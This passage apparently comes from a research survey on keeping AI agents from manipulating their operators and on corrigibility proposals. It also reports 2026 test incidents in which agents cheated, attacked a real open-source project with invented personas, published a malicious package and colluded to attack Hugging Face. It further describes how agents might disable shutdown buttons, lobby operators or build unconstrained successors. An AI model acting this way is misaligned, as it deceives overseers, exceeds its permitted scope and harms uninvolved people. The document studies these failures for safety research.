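infiltration = *I*(*V*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *B*ₜ).

Here *V* is the inside, *B* the boundary, *E* the environment and *t* the time. The formula gives how many bits of information the environment adds about the next state of the inside once you know the present states of the inside and the boundary.

Suppose an operator is equally likely to approve or reject a drug, and a hidden brain implant determines the decision. Even someone who knew everything the operator had seen and thought would learn one more bit about the decision from the implant's setting, so the infiltration is 1 bit. If the operator instead decides by reading the safety study, knowing what the operator saw already accounts for the study's influence, so the infiltration is 0.

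This rule would forbid the agent from editing its programmers' brains and allow the safety study. But it would also allow a report that hides a bad result, because false reports also reach people through their eyes.

Limiting how much information people leak about themselves might help more. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* observes that people would probably take evasive action if they feared someone could predict them well. The agent has to predict what its operators will overlook to hide a result successfully, but it needs to know much less about them to run a sound study. Still, operators reveal a good deal about themselves just by asking questions.

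An AI would also have to find the boundaries. The same article suggests using causal discovery, which works out from data what affects what. Its author asked a researcher in the field whether this could identify agents in the real world and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly". Readers have objected that boundaries move. When a grasshopper jumps, it meets different air and grass, so its blanket must either change completely or include a huge number of variables. An operator who keeps notes in a shared file and checks results with the agent's own software doesn't have a clear boundary either.

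According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, one advantage of the approach is that AI systems could respect people's boundaries without valuing people for their own sake. But a drug has to enter the body and change it, so a strict ban on infiltration would forbid the agent from treating an operator who had the disease. Designers could make an exception for treatment with consent, though they would then have to stop the agent from obtaining consent by deception.

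### Whether people can still get what they want

Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction concerns what people can achieve, whatever the agent's motives. For any goal *P*, let *V*ₚ(on) be how well people can expect to achieve *P* if they switch the agent on and then pursue *P* as well as they know how. *V*ₚ(off) is the same figure if they leave it off. The agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals if

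*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off) for every goal *P* in the set.

Turner illustrates manipulation with someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If they end up buying the blue pair no matter which pair they originally liked, the AI has probably manipulated them. It has also obstructed them for most of the preferences they might have had.

In the drug example, bold operators might think the harm from a failed drug is half the benefit of a working one, while cautious operators might think it is twice the benefit. If the operators leave the agent off, there is no drug and the value is 0.

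| Plan | Value to bold operators | Value to cautious operators |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent off | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden result | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Safety study | 0.44 | 0.38 |

After the agent hides the result, cautious and bold operators both approve the drug 90% of the time, much like the person who always buys blue shoes. This is worse for the cautious operators than having no agent. The study obstructs neither group, so non-obstruction permits it. Non-obstruction also rules out hiding the result, but only if the set of goals includes the cautious one. If the set included only the bold operators' goal, the deception would be allowed. No agent can be non-obstructive for every goal, because one possible goal is never to switch on an AI.

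The test also depends on how capable people are. Operators who are good at statistics might spot a hidden result that others would miss, so the same agent would obstruct them less. Turner therefore includes people's abilities in the calculation. He presents non-obstruction as a way to think about safety, not as a design, because nobody can write down what a person would do to pursue every possible goal.

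His idea does help explain why designers want a corrigible agent. They don't know exactly what they will want later, and being able to correct the agent keeps more possibilities open. Turner also points out that corrigibility isn't always enough, because an agent might accept every correction but act so quickly that nobody can correct it in time.

### Protecting the ability to choose

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that keeping people's present options open is not enough. In their view, an AI that tries to do what people intend will tend to change those intentions, because some are easier to satisfy than others. They want designers to make preserving human agency an explicit primary goal, separate from the agent's ordinary reward, even if a request to cure cancer already implies that the AI shouldn't take away people's control over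 their lives.

By their account, people have agency only if they can predict the results of their actions and change the world. The safety study helps the operators predict what will happen if they approve drug A. Hiding its result makes their predictions worse, even if they still feel fully in control.

However, Mitelut and colleagues also want to know how an interaction will affect people's agency later. In their simulations, AI systems that were truthful and didn't coerce anyone could still change people's goals drastically, even when other influences were 10 to 100 times stronger. These were simple simulations, so we can't infer much about a real laboratory from the figures. But they illustrate why someone judging one study at a time could miss a gradual change. Each sound recommendation might make the operators a little less likely to consider a drug that the agent hadn't suggested.

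They suggest setting a fixed limit on how much an AI may influence people's values, and accept that protecting agency may reduce economic benefits. A fixed limit might slow a cure if explaining the evidence also changed how the operators weighed risk against benefit. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge for themselves the long-term effects on human agency. This conflicts with proposals to keep the agent ignorant of its operators' minds, because it would need to understand those minds well to make such judgements.

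### Influence without an incentive

Even with a perfect definition of manipulation, just removing the agent's incentive to manipulate wouldn't be safe. In their weapons example, Armstrong and Gorman showed that a system may use one variable as a stand-in for another that its designers have protected. The same problem could affect drug A.

Suppose that in earlier projects, every dramatic report made the operators highly confident and led to three meetings instead of one, and approval rose from 50% to 90%. The designers protect the operators' confidence by scoring every report as if that confidence had stayed ordinary. But if the system has learned to predict approval from the number of meetings, a dramatic report still scores 0.54, the same as without the protection.

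This can happen whenever the protected variable and an unprotected one have mutual information, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. *Counterfactual control incentives* argues this in general terms, starting with an agent that can't observe the operators' confidence. The agent would still learn that dramatic reports led to more meetings and approvals. Letting it observe their confidence, and then holding confidence fixed, might weaken that pattern, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear. Carey and colleagues had briefly warned of this in the paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticised, writing that the lack of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it.

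The agent can also influence its operators as a side effect, without any proxy. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post considers the extreme case of a website where every post it could show would change readers' opinions. The website will then influence its readers whichever posts it shows. Similarly, any honest report on a promising drug should change what the operators believe.

The same commenter noticed that the game could make players spend money without changing their opinions or skills. It could match them with an opponent who steals everything they own, so they have to buy replacements. Similarly, the disease agent might submit its report on a day when the most lenient operator is in charge. For reasons like this, the commenter prefers to say that these methods suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

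Armstrong had earlier avoided the proxy problem by basing the agent's score on a random future event unconnected to anything the agent does now. For example, the designers might build a machine that has a tiny chance of approving whatever drug the agent submits, then score the agent as if approval were certain. Nothing about the operators could act as a proxy for the machine, and the agent would gain nothing by deceiving them. But drug C would score 0.7 and drug A only 0.6, so the agent would again submit the drug that the real operators were likely to reject.

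### Keeping the usual signs of success

Armstrong has also suggested a method that doesn't require designers to define every kind of bad behaviour. In his example, an AI has seen surgeons remove tumours and learned to score operations by how few cancer cells remain. It can copy the surgeons with a scalpel, remove the tumour more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which leaves no cancer cells.

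To rule out the acid, the AI looks for other features that usually accompany a high score. Patients who have successful operations tend to survive for years, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. They also complain about pain and are more likely to develop dementia, because they live longer. The AI tries to increase its score while keeping these features about as common as before. Laser surgery meets this condition better than dissolving the patient because it preserves most of these features.

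Like quantilization, this keeps the AI close to what people already do, but Armstrong thinks its settings would be easier to adjust. Designers can ask which features matter, but have no obvious way to choose a quantilizer's fraction *q*. If the AI must preserve the features too closely, it goes back to using the scalpel. Even with a looser setting, it might cause unnecessary pain, preserve the risk of dementia, and remind patients to thank the surgeon and fill in their tax returns.

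The same method could treat the operators' behaviour as one feature of a successful project. Operators usually ask awkward questions, send some reports back and reject about half of the drugs. If the agent hid a bad result and they approved 90% of its drugs, this would look unusual. But a good safety study would also change this pattern. An agent could also preserve the pattern by prompting the operators to ask a few awkward questions.

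Armstrong would let people tell the AI which features it may change. Patients could say they would be happy with less pain and a shorter hospital stay. Operators could say they don't mind approving more drugs if the extra approvals follow studies that an independent laboratory has checked. People could then permit particular kinds of persuasion without defining manipulation in general.

Armstrong recommends that the AI start with small changes and ask for people's opinions before making larger ones. He recognises that their answers won't be fully reliable, because a capable AI may describe its preferred options more attractively even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The AI would therefore have to treat their approval as biased evidence of what they want and be more cautious than they asked it to be.

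## Would a more capable agent keep within the limit?

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as an AI gets better at describing its plans, and other limits may weaken in the same way. Designers need a limit that still holds when the agent becomes more capable, learns new things or builds other agents.

Yudkowsky doubts that designers can make such a limit hold by adding rules, because of what he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If an agent's goal strongly favours a plan and its designers forbid that plan, the best one left is usually a close relative that the rule doesn't cover. LessWrong's *Corrigibility* applies this problem to manipulation of the operators. An agent that loses points for "manipulation" would still gain from what the manipulation would have achieved, so it has a reason to get the operators to do the same thing by some means that doesn't technically count as manipulation.

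The following invented figures show how this might happen with the disease agent.

| Plan | Recorded cures | Rule that would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a good early result | 80,000 | No false statements |
| Report only the good results, all of them true | 79,000 | No omissions |
| Report everything, but put the bad result in an appendix that nobody reads | 77,000 | No hiding things in long documents |
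| Get a patients' charity to put pressure on the operators | 74,000 | No working through outsiders |
| Report honestly and clearly | 60,000 | None |

The first three rules together reduce the agent's recorded cures by only 6,000, and it still manipulates the operators. A weak agent might think of only the first and last plans. One rule would make it honest, and its designers might conclude that the rule worked. A more capable agent would think of all five plans, and probably others that the designers hadn't listed, so they would learn little about it by testing the weak one.

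An agent can also avoid a limit by building another agent that doesn't have it. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory and must stop making petrol cars when people press a button. It can build a second assembly line, run by one of two versions of a second agent. One version stops when it receives a signal. The other can't receive signals and always makes petrol cars. Both cost the same to build. One of Holtman's designs for the first agent itself obeys the button but is indifferent about which version it builds. If the version that can't be stopped were slightly cheaper, the first agent would presumably build that one.

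LessWrong's entry concludes that designers should build an agent with no reason to deceive them, rather than one that searches for ways to deceive them, even if they expect the search to fail.

### Paying the agent not to mind

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. To prevent this, a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

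*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The reward for shutting down has to be exactly right, because an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will try to control the button, as Thornley later proved. The agent therefore calculates the reward itself.

Let *N* be the agent's normal score, *S* its score for shutting down properly, and *a* what it does before anyone decides about the button. If nobody presses the button, it gets *N*. If somebody does, it gets *S* + *θ*(*a*), where the correction term is

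*θ*(*a*) = E[*N* | *a*, no press] − E[*S* | *a*, press].

Suppose the agent expects to score 60 if it keeps running and 10 if it shuts down, and the operators press the button half the time. Without the correction, it expects an average of 35. It could get 59 by giving up one point's worth of work to disable the button, so it disables it. With the correction, *θ* is 50 and the agent expects 60 whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button would now lose a point and gain nothing. After a press, the agent keeps the 50 points whatever it does, so it gets 60 if it shuts down and 50 if it refuses.

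The correction works because it makes the agent's total expected score equal to E[*N* | *a*, no press], so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. This causes two problems.

The first concerns successors. Suppose the agent replaces itself with a new version that ignores the button. After a press, the new version earns 0 for shutting down instead of 10, but *θ* rises from 50 to 60 to make up the difference. The agent still expects 60, so it has no reason to pass on its willingness to shut down, and will leave it out if that saves any work. Soares and colleagues had listed five requirements for a corrigible agent, including that it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. According to Holtman, Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail this requirement.

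The second problem is that the agent may use the button as an "outcome pump", a LessWrong term for a device that gets a wanted result by cancelling the unwanted ones. Say a trial has a 60% chance of producing 100 cures and otherwise produces none, so the agent expects 60. If the agent can persuade the operators to switch it off whenever the trial fails, they will leave it on only when the trial succeeds, so E[*N* | *a*, no press] rises to 100. The agent now has a reason to manipulate the operators into pressing the button, although the correction was meant to remove its interest in what they did.

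### Holtman's safety layer

Koen Holtman changed how the agent calculates its compensation. In his example, the agent makes cars in a factory, earning 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press the button, it loses 2 points for each new petrol car. They will press it after the sixth of 25 steps unless the agent lobbies them. At each step, the agent can make 10 cars of either kind, or make 9 petrol cars and use its remaining resources to lobby.

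In Holtman's simulations, an agent without his compensation lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When one act of lobbying could delay the button press by two steps, people never pressed the button. Agents with the compensation never lobbied, even when one act could delay the press by five steps.

If somebody presses the button when the world is in state *x*, the compensation is

*V*old(*x*) − *V*new(*x*).

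*V*old(*x*) is what an agent with the old goal could still earn from that state, and *V*new(*x*) is what an agent with the new goal could earn from it. This prevents the trick with the trial, because if the trial fails and the operators then press the button, *V*old is the value of carrying on after a failed trial. The agent therefore gains nothing from the timing.

It also gives the agent a reason to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. *V*new is calculated for an agent that really follows the new goal, so in the earlier example the compensation stays at 50 even if the agent's successor ignores the button. That successor gets 50 after a press, while one that shuts down gets 60. Holtman proves that his agent has this reason as long as there is some chance that people will press the button.

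His main theorem has two parts. Until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one whose old goal will never change. Afterwards it acts exactly like one that has only the new goal. The proof requires three conditions:

- The agent's best actions always leave its own goals unaltered.
- The score for an event doesn't depend on which goal the agent has.
- Nothing else in the world reacts to which goal the agent has.

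Holtman tests the first condition with an imaginary cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation rule. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for altering its goals, it refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very high penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection from giant meteorites, and would make it easy to blackmail.

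Holtman discovered the need for the third condition when he couldn't complete the proof without it. An agent could build a machine that wrecks electric-car production whenever it detects an agent with only the new goal. The real agent has the old goal, the new goal and the compensation rule, so it never sets the machine off. But *V*new describes an agent with only the new goal, so the machine lowers *V*new and raises the compensation. In Holtman's simulation, the agent built the machine and then lobbied people to press the button sooner. He designed a more complicated version that doesn't need this condition, but the case shows how an agent might exploit an assumption its designers hadn't noticed.

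The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent pressing or disabling the button for some other reason. In one simulation, disabling it changed how many cars the agent made in that step. The agent left the button alone if disabling it meant 1% fewer cars, but pressed or disabled it if doing so meant 1% more. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. For example, the agent could treat the absence of regular messages, signed with a secret key, as a press. If the messages stopped, it would have to steal the key to keep itself running.

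For the second assembly line, Holtman adds a penalty that applies if an agent with the new goal could not earn a minimum score from the current state. The factory agent then builds the version that can stop. But if the second line makes only petrol engines, the penalty has no effect, because the score counts only complete cars. In that case, Holtman relies on his expectation that capable agents will usually want helpers they can redirect. This is plausible, but he hasn't proved it.

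The layer makes the agent slightly less useful. In one simulation, the agent spent the sixth step improving its petrol-car line, although people were about to press the button and it would never use the improvement. It could predict the press but ignored it when deciding what to build.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method to a terminal where operators can give the agent a new goal at any time. Holtman chose compensation over a penalty for manipulation because an agent with a lot to gain would search hard for loopholes in the penalty. He claims only that the layer will partially, and sometimes fully, suppress the agent's reason to manipulate how people update its goal.

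Even a perfect layer of this kind would leave most of the problem unsolved for the disease agent. Until the operators give it a new goal, it acts as if it will always want to cure the disease, so it exaggerates its results to get more laboratories, as Thornley's agent does.

### One goal instead of two

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to give the agent a task as its goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that earlier work on shutdown had failed largely because the agent also cared about its task. An agent meant to cure cancer and also be corrigible has two goals, and the first works against the second because the agent can't cure anyone after it is shut down.

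Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. It would work on a cure because its operators had told it to, and stop when they told it to. In essays published in 2024, he describes such an agent responding to a request for coffee. It would confirm that the person wanted it black, check that nobody would get burned or object to losing the coffee, and then simply bring the cup. It would also look for flaws in its own design and report them.

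This agent would be useful, but only at a speed its operators could follow. Harms thinks there is perhaps a 25% chance that people will need an agent to work too fast, or on plans too complicated, for a team of wise operators to check. The agent would also obey bad orders. If its operators told it to make a biological weapon, it would make one after checking several times that they understood the consequences.

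Harms considers his own plan extremely dangerous. He imagines an agent that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would serve its concern for paperclips very well but go badly against its concern for corrigibility. When Wiblin asked how anybody could know which concern would prevail, Harms said they couldn't.

An easier way to stop an agent from seeking power might be to give it a goal for which power is useless. Harms's example is Sleepy-Bot, whose only goal is to switch itself off. Even if it were vastly more intelligent than people, it might switch off at once and leave the world much as it was. But he thinks such agents strongly tend to be useless. People want machines that are good at many things, so they will keep choosing goals that power helps to achieve. A small error in training could also produce an agent that seeks power.

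Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, are more hopeful about this kind of agent. They propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because this could give an early warning. An AI that became able to take over its own controls would use them to switch itself off, and its developers would notice. Operators might get useful work from such an AI by promising to shut it down when it finished, but it would then have a reason to convince them that the work was finished when it wasn't. Soares and colleagues had objected that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

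### Teaching an agent what manipulation is

Designers who want corrigibility to be an agent's only goal need to know what corrigibility consists of. Harms describes it as keeping people informed and able to correct the agent's mistakes, even when the agent becomes more powerful than they are. He has tried to turn part of this description into a measure of how much power a person has.

His example is Queen Alice, who gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals have an average value of 70. If she ordered according to randomly chosen tastes, the average would be about 13, still measured by her real tastes. Her power is the difference, about 57.

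Suppose the servants ignore her orders, read her tastes from her face and always bring pizza. Her meals now have a value of 80, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference. An AI agent treating a disease would leave its operators powerless in the same way if it correctly guessed which drugs they would approve and went ahead without asking.

Harms acknowledged that this measure almost certainly doesn't capture what he means by corrigibility. The part about manipulation compares people's values with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. One critic pointed out that this would discourage the agent from talking to people about the history of philosophy, in case they learned something that changed their values. It would also stop the agent from protecting them against manipulation by others. Harms agreed that his formula was inadequate and suggested comparing people's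 values with what they would be if the agent had frozen for only a moment. This would let the agent build them a fortress against outside influence if they asked for one.

Harms would rely less on formulas and more on training the agent with examples of corrigible behaviour. The same critic worried that the examples would contain several inconsitent ideas of what "don't manipulate" means, and that the agent would learn a sensible one only by luck. Harms replied that designers should begin with uncontroversial examples from a few familiar tasks, train the agent to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relax that restriction.

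A discussion between Harms and another reader suggests that the worry is justified. Harms imagined wanting on Monday to enjoy exercise by Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his brain. He thought a corrigible AI should ignore this wish and follow his instructions. The other reader thought it should ask him how he wanted to be changed, if at all. If each had written a training example about this case, the examples would have taught the agent different things.

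Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that training an agent to be capable may undo its training to be corrigible. He compares this to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 to 222 + 222. The system may give that answer in training but is likely to go back to ordinary arithmetic on new problems. Similarly, almost every task teaches an agent to protect itself from interference. Even a corrigible agent should take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy its circuits, but it must somehow learn not to protect itself from its operators' corrections.

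Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his proposal, but says nobody has published an experiment demonstrating the effect. His own proposal has hardly any experimental support either. At the time of the interview, nobody had published a benchmark or trained a model to test it. A month later, he published a post about serious flaws in it.

### Mistakes that correct themselves

Paul Christiano, who doubted the value of agents that don't model people, is more optimistic about corrigible ones. In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more so. His argument has three steps:

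1. The agent tries to do what its overseer would want it to do now.
2. The overseer wants it to correct its mistakes about what they want.
3. An agent that is partly mistaken therefore has a reason to improve its understanding, and to build successors that serve the overseer's real wishes instead of copying its own errors.

Suppose the disease agent thinks its operators care more about speed than they do. If its goal is speed, it has a reason to hide the misunderstanding, because it would cure people more slowly after a correction. But if its goal is to do what the operators want now, it has a reason to find out whether it has misunderstood them. Christiano compares the second agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the path, while other people see AI safety as more like walking along a narrow beam.

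He also thinks the limit could become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of people to know that they dislike being misled. If it is considering a report because the report would mislead them, it should be able to predict that they would object. As its predictions improve, it should become less likely to get this wrong. This might rule out the second plan in the table, since the operators would object to the agent's selection of true results if they knew the reason for it.

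The argument applies only to an agent that starts in the ravine. Christiano says that if an agent is corrigible only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, even a slight difference in values could make them enemies. He also recognises that some small changes to an agent's mind would take it out of the ravine, and that an agent that learned to be corrigible in training may not remain so in unfamiliar situations.

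Harms uses a similar picture of a basin that draws agents towards corrigibility, but he doubts that it includes agents that only try to follow people's preferences. Such an agent might overestimate how much people value happiness, and would then have a reason to hide this mistake if revealing it would lead to a less happy future. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when a more intelligent version reconsidered the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would affect how the agent reasoned and wouldn't be a rule for it to reconsider.

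They may both be right, but about different agents. The successor agents Christiano describes improve because each one still wants to know what its overseer thinks. If one of them stopped wanting this, the improvement would stop.

### Restraint from the rest of the plan

In January 2025 the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested that designers might find a safer model in the way people pursue subgoals. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But if they have to get cocoa first, they will care about the oven, eggs and milk while getting it, because they need them for the cake. They get the cocoa without wrecking the kitchen, even though nobody has given them a list of things to leave alone.

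A subgoal therefore comes with restraints that a final goal lacks. Someone pursuing a subgoal has a reason to leave useful resources for the rest of the plan and to let others see what is going on. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that an AI might be corrigible if all its goals were subgoals, with no final goal. They presented this as an idea for further research and didn't have a design.

This could work well for a drug designer that treats its job as one part of a hospital's work. Doctors will need accurate trial records, so falsifying them to get a drug approved would undermine the rest of that work. The agent also has a reason to stop if the hospital no longer needs the drug.

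But the restraint covers only what the larger plan needs. If that plan is the agent's own plan to cure the disease, it may not need the operators' good judgement. The agent would preserve the laboratories and the chemicals but might still deceive them. Designers would have to get the agent to treat its operators' plans as the larger ones, which is much the same problem as making it corrigible.

### Putting the task last

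Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2025 that designers keep the task as a goal but rank it below everything else. His agent has five separate objectives. In order of priority, it must:

1. defer to people's commands
2. preserve their access to the off switch
3. tell the truth
4. have a low impact, which it measures with a version of Turner's attainable utility preservation
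5. do its task, for which it can earn only a limited reward.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a failure on a higher one. As a simplified example, suppose the agent either meets or fails each of the first four objectives and scores between 0 and 1 on its task. The weights could be 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the agent lies, it loses 4 points and can gain at most 3 from the two lower objectives. Exaggerating its results might raise its task score from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of only 0.2 points. The agent would therefore not lie for any cure, however valuable, whereas an agent under an ordinary penalty will lie if the gain is large enough.

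Nayebi proved that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a simple game where an AI and a person each have only some of the relevant information. The AI can act, switch itself off or wait for the person's decision. Nayebi also proved a result for agents that take many steps and can build other agents. Even if such an agent learns each objective imperfectly and makes planning errors, there is a limit on the probability that it will violate any of the safety objectives, and people still benefit overall.

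He also proved that no computer program can decide, for every agent an attacker may have altered, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. An attacker could make an agent run any program in the background, behave perfectly while the program is running, and disable its off switch if the program ever finishes. A general test for whether agents will misbehave would therefore also be a general test for whether programs will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists.

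Nayebi shows that designers can still efficiently check a particular agent's safety over a limited number of steps. They could perhaps check it for the length of a clinical trial, then check again before the next one. But they couldn't use a general test to approve every altered agent for ever.

Ranking the objectives stops the agent from sacrificing honesty to find more cures, but the agent still searches for the best plan that its measure of honesty allows. Suppose this measure counts only false statements. Reporting only some of the true results would then not lower the agent's honesty score, and the agent would do so if this raised its task score at all. The theorem allows for small errors in what the agent has learned, but the measure may be badly wrong about a clever plan.

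A strict ranking can also make the agent much less useful. If low impact were a matter of degree and the agent followed the ranking exactly, it would give up any number of cures to reduce its impact slightly. It might do nothing, like the agent with a very large impact penalty.

### What the agent does when it finds a gap

These proposals differ in whether the limit is an obstacle to the agent's goal or part of that goal. Suppose the disease agent discovers that it can edit the minutes of the operators' meetings, and nobody has made a rule about this.

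If the designers have only added rules or penalties to a goal that rewards manipulation, the agent edits the minutes whenever doing so serves that goal. If they have made it indifferent to what the operators decide, it gains nothing by influencing that decision, but it also has no reason to tell them about the problem. An agent whose goal is to be corrigible, as Harms and Christiano imagine it, tells them at once, because people who rely on false minutes can't correct it properly.

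Nayebi's agent has honesty as one of its goals, so it leaves the minutes alone if its measure of honesty covers them. Otherwise it behaves more like the first agent. For Wentworth and Lorell's agent, the answer depends on whether the larger plan needs accurate minutes.

A more capable agent finds more gaps in the limit. It exploits them if the limit is an obstacle to its goal, but reports them if the limit is part of that goal. Yudkowsky's objection is very strong against the first kind of agent and much weaker against the second, though designers still have to find a way to build the second.

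Developers may also struggle to tell which agent they have built. If training rewards an agent for reporting gaps, the first agent has a reason to report them too. It could report ten small gaps to earn its operators' trust while keeping quiet about a large one.

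## Do today's AI agents stay within the limits they are given?

Today's AI agents usually stay within the limits they are given, but in 2026 several attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. Most of these limits are instructions. Developers train a language model to do what people ask and avoid harm, then tell it what it may work on. They may also add filters that block dangerous activity and run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system.

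Most of the measurements come from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must break into a practice network and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. As in the disease proposal, the agent may act very forcefully in one place but should leave everything else alone.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in its tests tried to cheat, though none was told to. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it tries to reach its goal by doing something outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The cheating ranged from searching the Internet for an answer to attacking a computer that wasn't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for the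 newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI to look for cheating and it may have missed some.

Asking the agents what they had done was not a reliable check. They didn't always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

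### The 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, for 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the intended scope, across 10 of the runs. Its figures break down as follows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

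About 92% of the runs therefore stayed in scope. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's long effort.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and suggest changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

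Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The maintainer's approval mattered only because it might help the agent find the flag, so this is a real case of the instrumental reasoning described at the beginning.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents Internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. But in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed.

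The limit was also incomplete. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems they should leave alone, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the Internet. AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with this kind of training to leave strangers alone. An operator who asks an agent to cure a disease might also assume that this instruction is unnecessary.

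### Whether a clearer limit would have worked

AISI and Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident to see what would have stopped the agent. Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the original run. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because every replay started from that point, the 83% doesn't measure the chance of an attack in a new run.

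To give Mythos 5 better information, AISI edited the summary of earlier events it received to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. Sometimes the model agreed that attacking the person was harmful and then attacked anyway. Other times it wrongly concluded that the person was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the errors favoured whatever let the model continue with its task.

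Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its own tests, and describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no Internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

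The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made these signs clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. An internal research model originally stopped as soon as it identified its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A clear instruction would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have found a reason to ignore it.

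Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. It searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other incident as serious as these four. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although only 9.2 million of the transcripts got a closer look, after an automated scan selected them mainly for signs of Internet access. Judging by Anthropic's description, the search also didn't cover customers' conversations.

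### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that July, a much larger group of agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

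Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI hadn't actually included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting the flags.

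The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the results would be widely useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others would learn something. The incentive diagrams described earlier are based on the assumption that one agent is maximising its own score, which doesn't fit this behaviour well. If agents will give up their own scores to help each other, removing one agent's reason to manipulate people may not be enough to prevent manipulation.

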